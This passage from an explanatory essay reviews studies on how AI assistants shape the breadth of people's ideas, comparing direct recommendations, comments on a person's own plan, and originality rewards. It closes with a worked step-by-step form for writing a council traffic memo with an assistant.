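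Help without ready-made ideas can also narrow people's thinking. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues found this when they gave people general strategies for inventing uses for objects, and Wan and Kalman note that variety across the group was also lower after the guidance stopped. If every resident gets the same question, such as "Who else does the traffic affect?", they could all end up thinking in the same direction.

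### Recommendations or comments on a person's own plan

An assistant can wait until people have explained what they intend to do, then comment on their reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with direct recommendations in an investment task. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose among 31 funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old. They first built a portfolio alone, then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

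At the press of a button, the recommending assistant named funds to buy or sell. The other required people to write down their plan and reasons, then returned the text with comments inserted. Its instructions were to point out gaps without recommending particular funds, though it occasionally mentioned some.

| | Recommendations | Comments on the person's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who reported new insights | 67% | 52% |
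| Funds whose details they opened | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Time for the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

In interviews, people tended to say the recommendations introduced them to funds they had not considered. One said they made it more likely "to think about things you didn't think of before". Comments could also do this. One person had planned to buy one of two biotechnology funds, and had not thought of holding both until reading in a comment that the two had different focuses.

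The two measures of breadth favor different assistants. More people reported new insights with the recommendations, but only 14 compared with 11. People opened about 50% more funds when they had to write a plan. That count is closer to a record of what they considered, though people can open a fund's details without weighing it. With so few participants and no significance tests, neither result is secure. Both assistants also kept all 31 funds on the screen, whereas a writer starting from a blank page has no list of options to look at.

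The difference in time between the two assistants is clearer, and nearly all of it comes from writing the plan, which took an average of 8.4 minutes. Participants were almost evenly split on which they preferred, 11 to 10 in favour of recommendations.

### Rewarding originality

Jo and Raghavan kept the assistant the same and changed what people were paid for. In their short-story experiment, half of the 200 participants imagined entering a competition with thousands of entries, and only the most original stories earned a bonus. The other half imagined a writing class, where every story that met a standard for organisation and technique earned a bonus. In the product-pitch experiment, 400 people wrote about the same digital camera and were rewarded either for originality or for clear, informative writing.

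Among people with AI, the reward for originality made the pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but not significantly. In both experiments, people with AI who competed on originality still wrote less varied texts than people without AI.

People rewarded for originality still used the assistant but kept less of its text. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI when the reward was for originality, compared with 87% when it was for quality. In the story experiment, people seeking originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, with no matching gain in variety. Their own editing probably mattered more than the extra prompting. The originality reward also lowered technical quality somewhat.

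The two rewards had different goals, but only one of them also made people compete with each other. Everyone also described a camera with the same features, so more varied pitches did not mean a wider set of options. A council that rewarded originality might simply receive stranger letters. Rewarding workable proposals that nobody else had made would be closer to what it needs, but these experiments did not test that.

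### Advice that comes only from interviews

The evidence for some sensible design advice is weaker than that from experiments on timing and rewriting. Bhat and colleagues' interviews suggest that inline suggestions should wait until the writer has finished a thought. But the study did not compare different delays, so it cannot show that waiting 20 seconds instead of two would lead people to consider more options.

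The investors' interviews suggest that comments help most while a plan is unfinished. People who already had a detailed plan tended to dismiss criticism or read it as confirmation, and one admitted to looking for sentences that supported their strategy. Participants also asked for a separate box for the reasoning behind each fund, instead of one large text field. Both ideas are easy to try, but the researchers did not assign people to receive comments early or late, or to use different boxes.

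### A worked example: a form for a policy memo

Suppose a council officer has to recommend what to do about drivers cutting through a residential street. The form below puts the tested steps in order. Filling it in takes 30 minutes, plus the time to write the memo.

| Step | Result behind it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List at least three options with the assistant closed | Less overlap with AI ideas in *Timing Matters*; variety that lasted when people planned the stories of Li and colleagues | 5 |
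| 2. Ask the assistant for ten options that work in different ways | Teams' pools grew from about 4 ideas to 20 in the study by Huang and colleagues | 4 |
| 3. Cut the list to three, with a reason for each option dropped | The same teams compared their ideas before developing them, and earned higher ratings | 5 |
| 4. Explain the preferred option and ask for comments, not a rewrite | Investors opened more funds when they wrote a plan for Reicherts and colleagues | 8 |
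| 5. Ask for the best case for the other two | Less one-sided essays with a late chatbot, as Zhi and colleagues found | 5 |
| 6. After any AI editing, check the memo against the list | Grammar edits changed students' positions in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues | 3 |

The officer starts with speed bumps, a camera and a road closure. The assistant adds retiming the lights, making the street one-way and several other measures. The officer drops the camera because of its cost and keeps the closure, the lights and the speed bumps. In step 4, the officer recommends closing the street during the school run, and the assistant points out that the explanation doesn't cover where the cars will go instead. In step 5, the assistant argues that retiming the lights would remove the drivers' reason for leaving the main road. The officer may still prefer the closure, but the memo now gives the council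 a real alternative. If an AI edit later cuts the sentence about the lights, step 6 will reveal it.

The eight minutes for step 4 come from the investment experiment, and the other times are allowances. Starting alone added a little over two minutes in *Timing Matters*, while Huang and colleagues gave teams 15 minutes for selection and development. Step 4 takes the most time and has the weakest evidence, so it is the first to drop when time is short. Nobody has tested the six steps together, and the "own ideas first" group in a randomised study would test only the beginning of the form.

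An officer with ten minutes and a pile of documents should probably open the assistant immediately, because the participants under time pressure did better when they did so. Planning when and how suggestions appear isn't worth the effort for a routine email.

The exhausted employee who wants help with a resignation letter could use steps 1, 2 and 5, which take 14 minutes. The employee lists resigning, shorter hours and a transfer, and the assistant adds unpaid leave and waiting a month. The assistant then makes the best case for the two options the employee likes least, before anyone drafts a letter.
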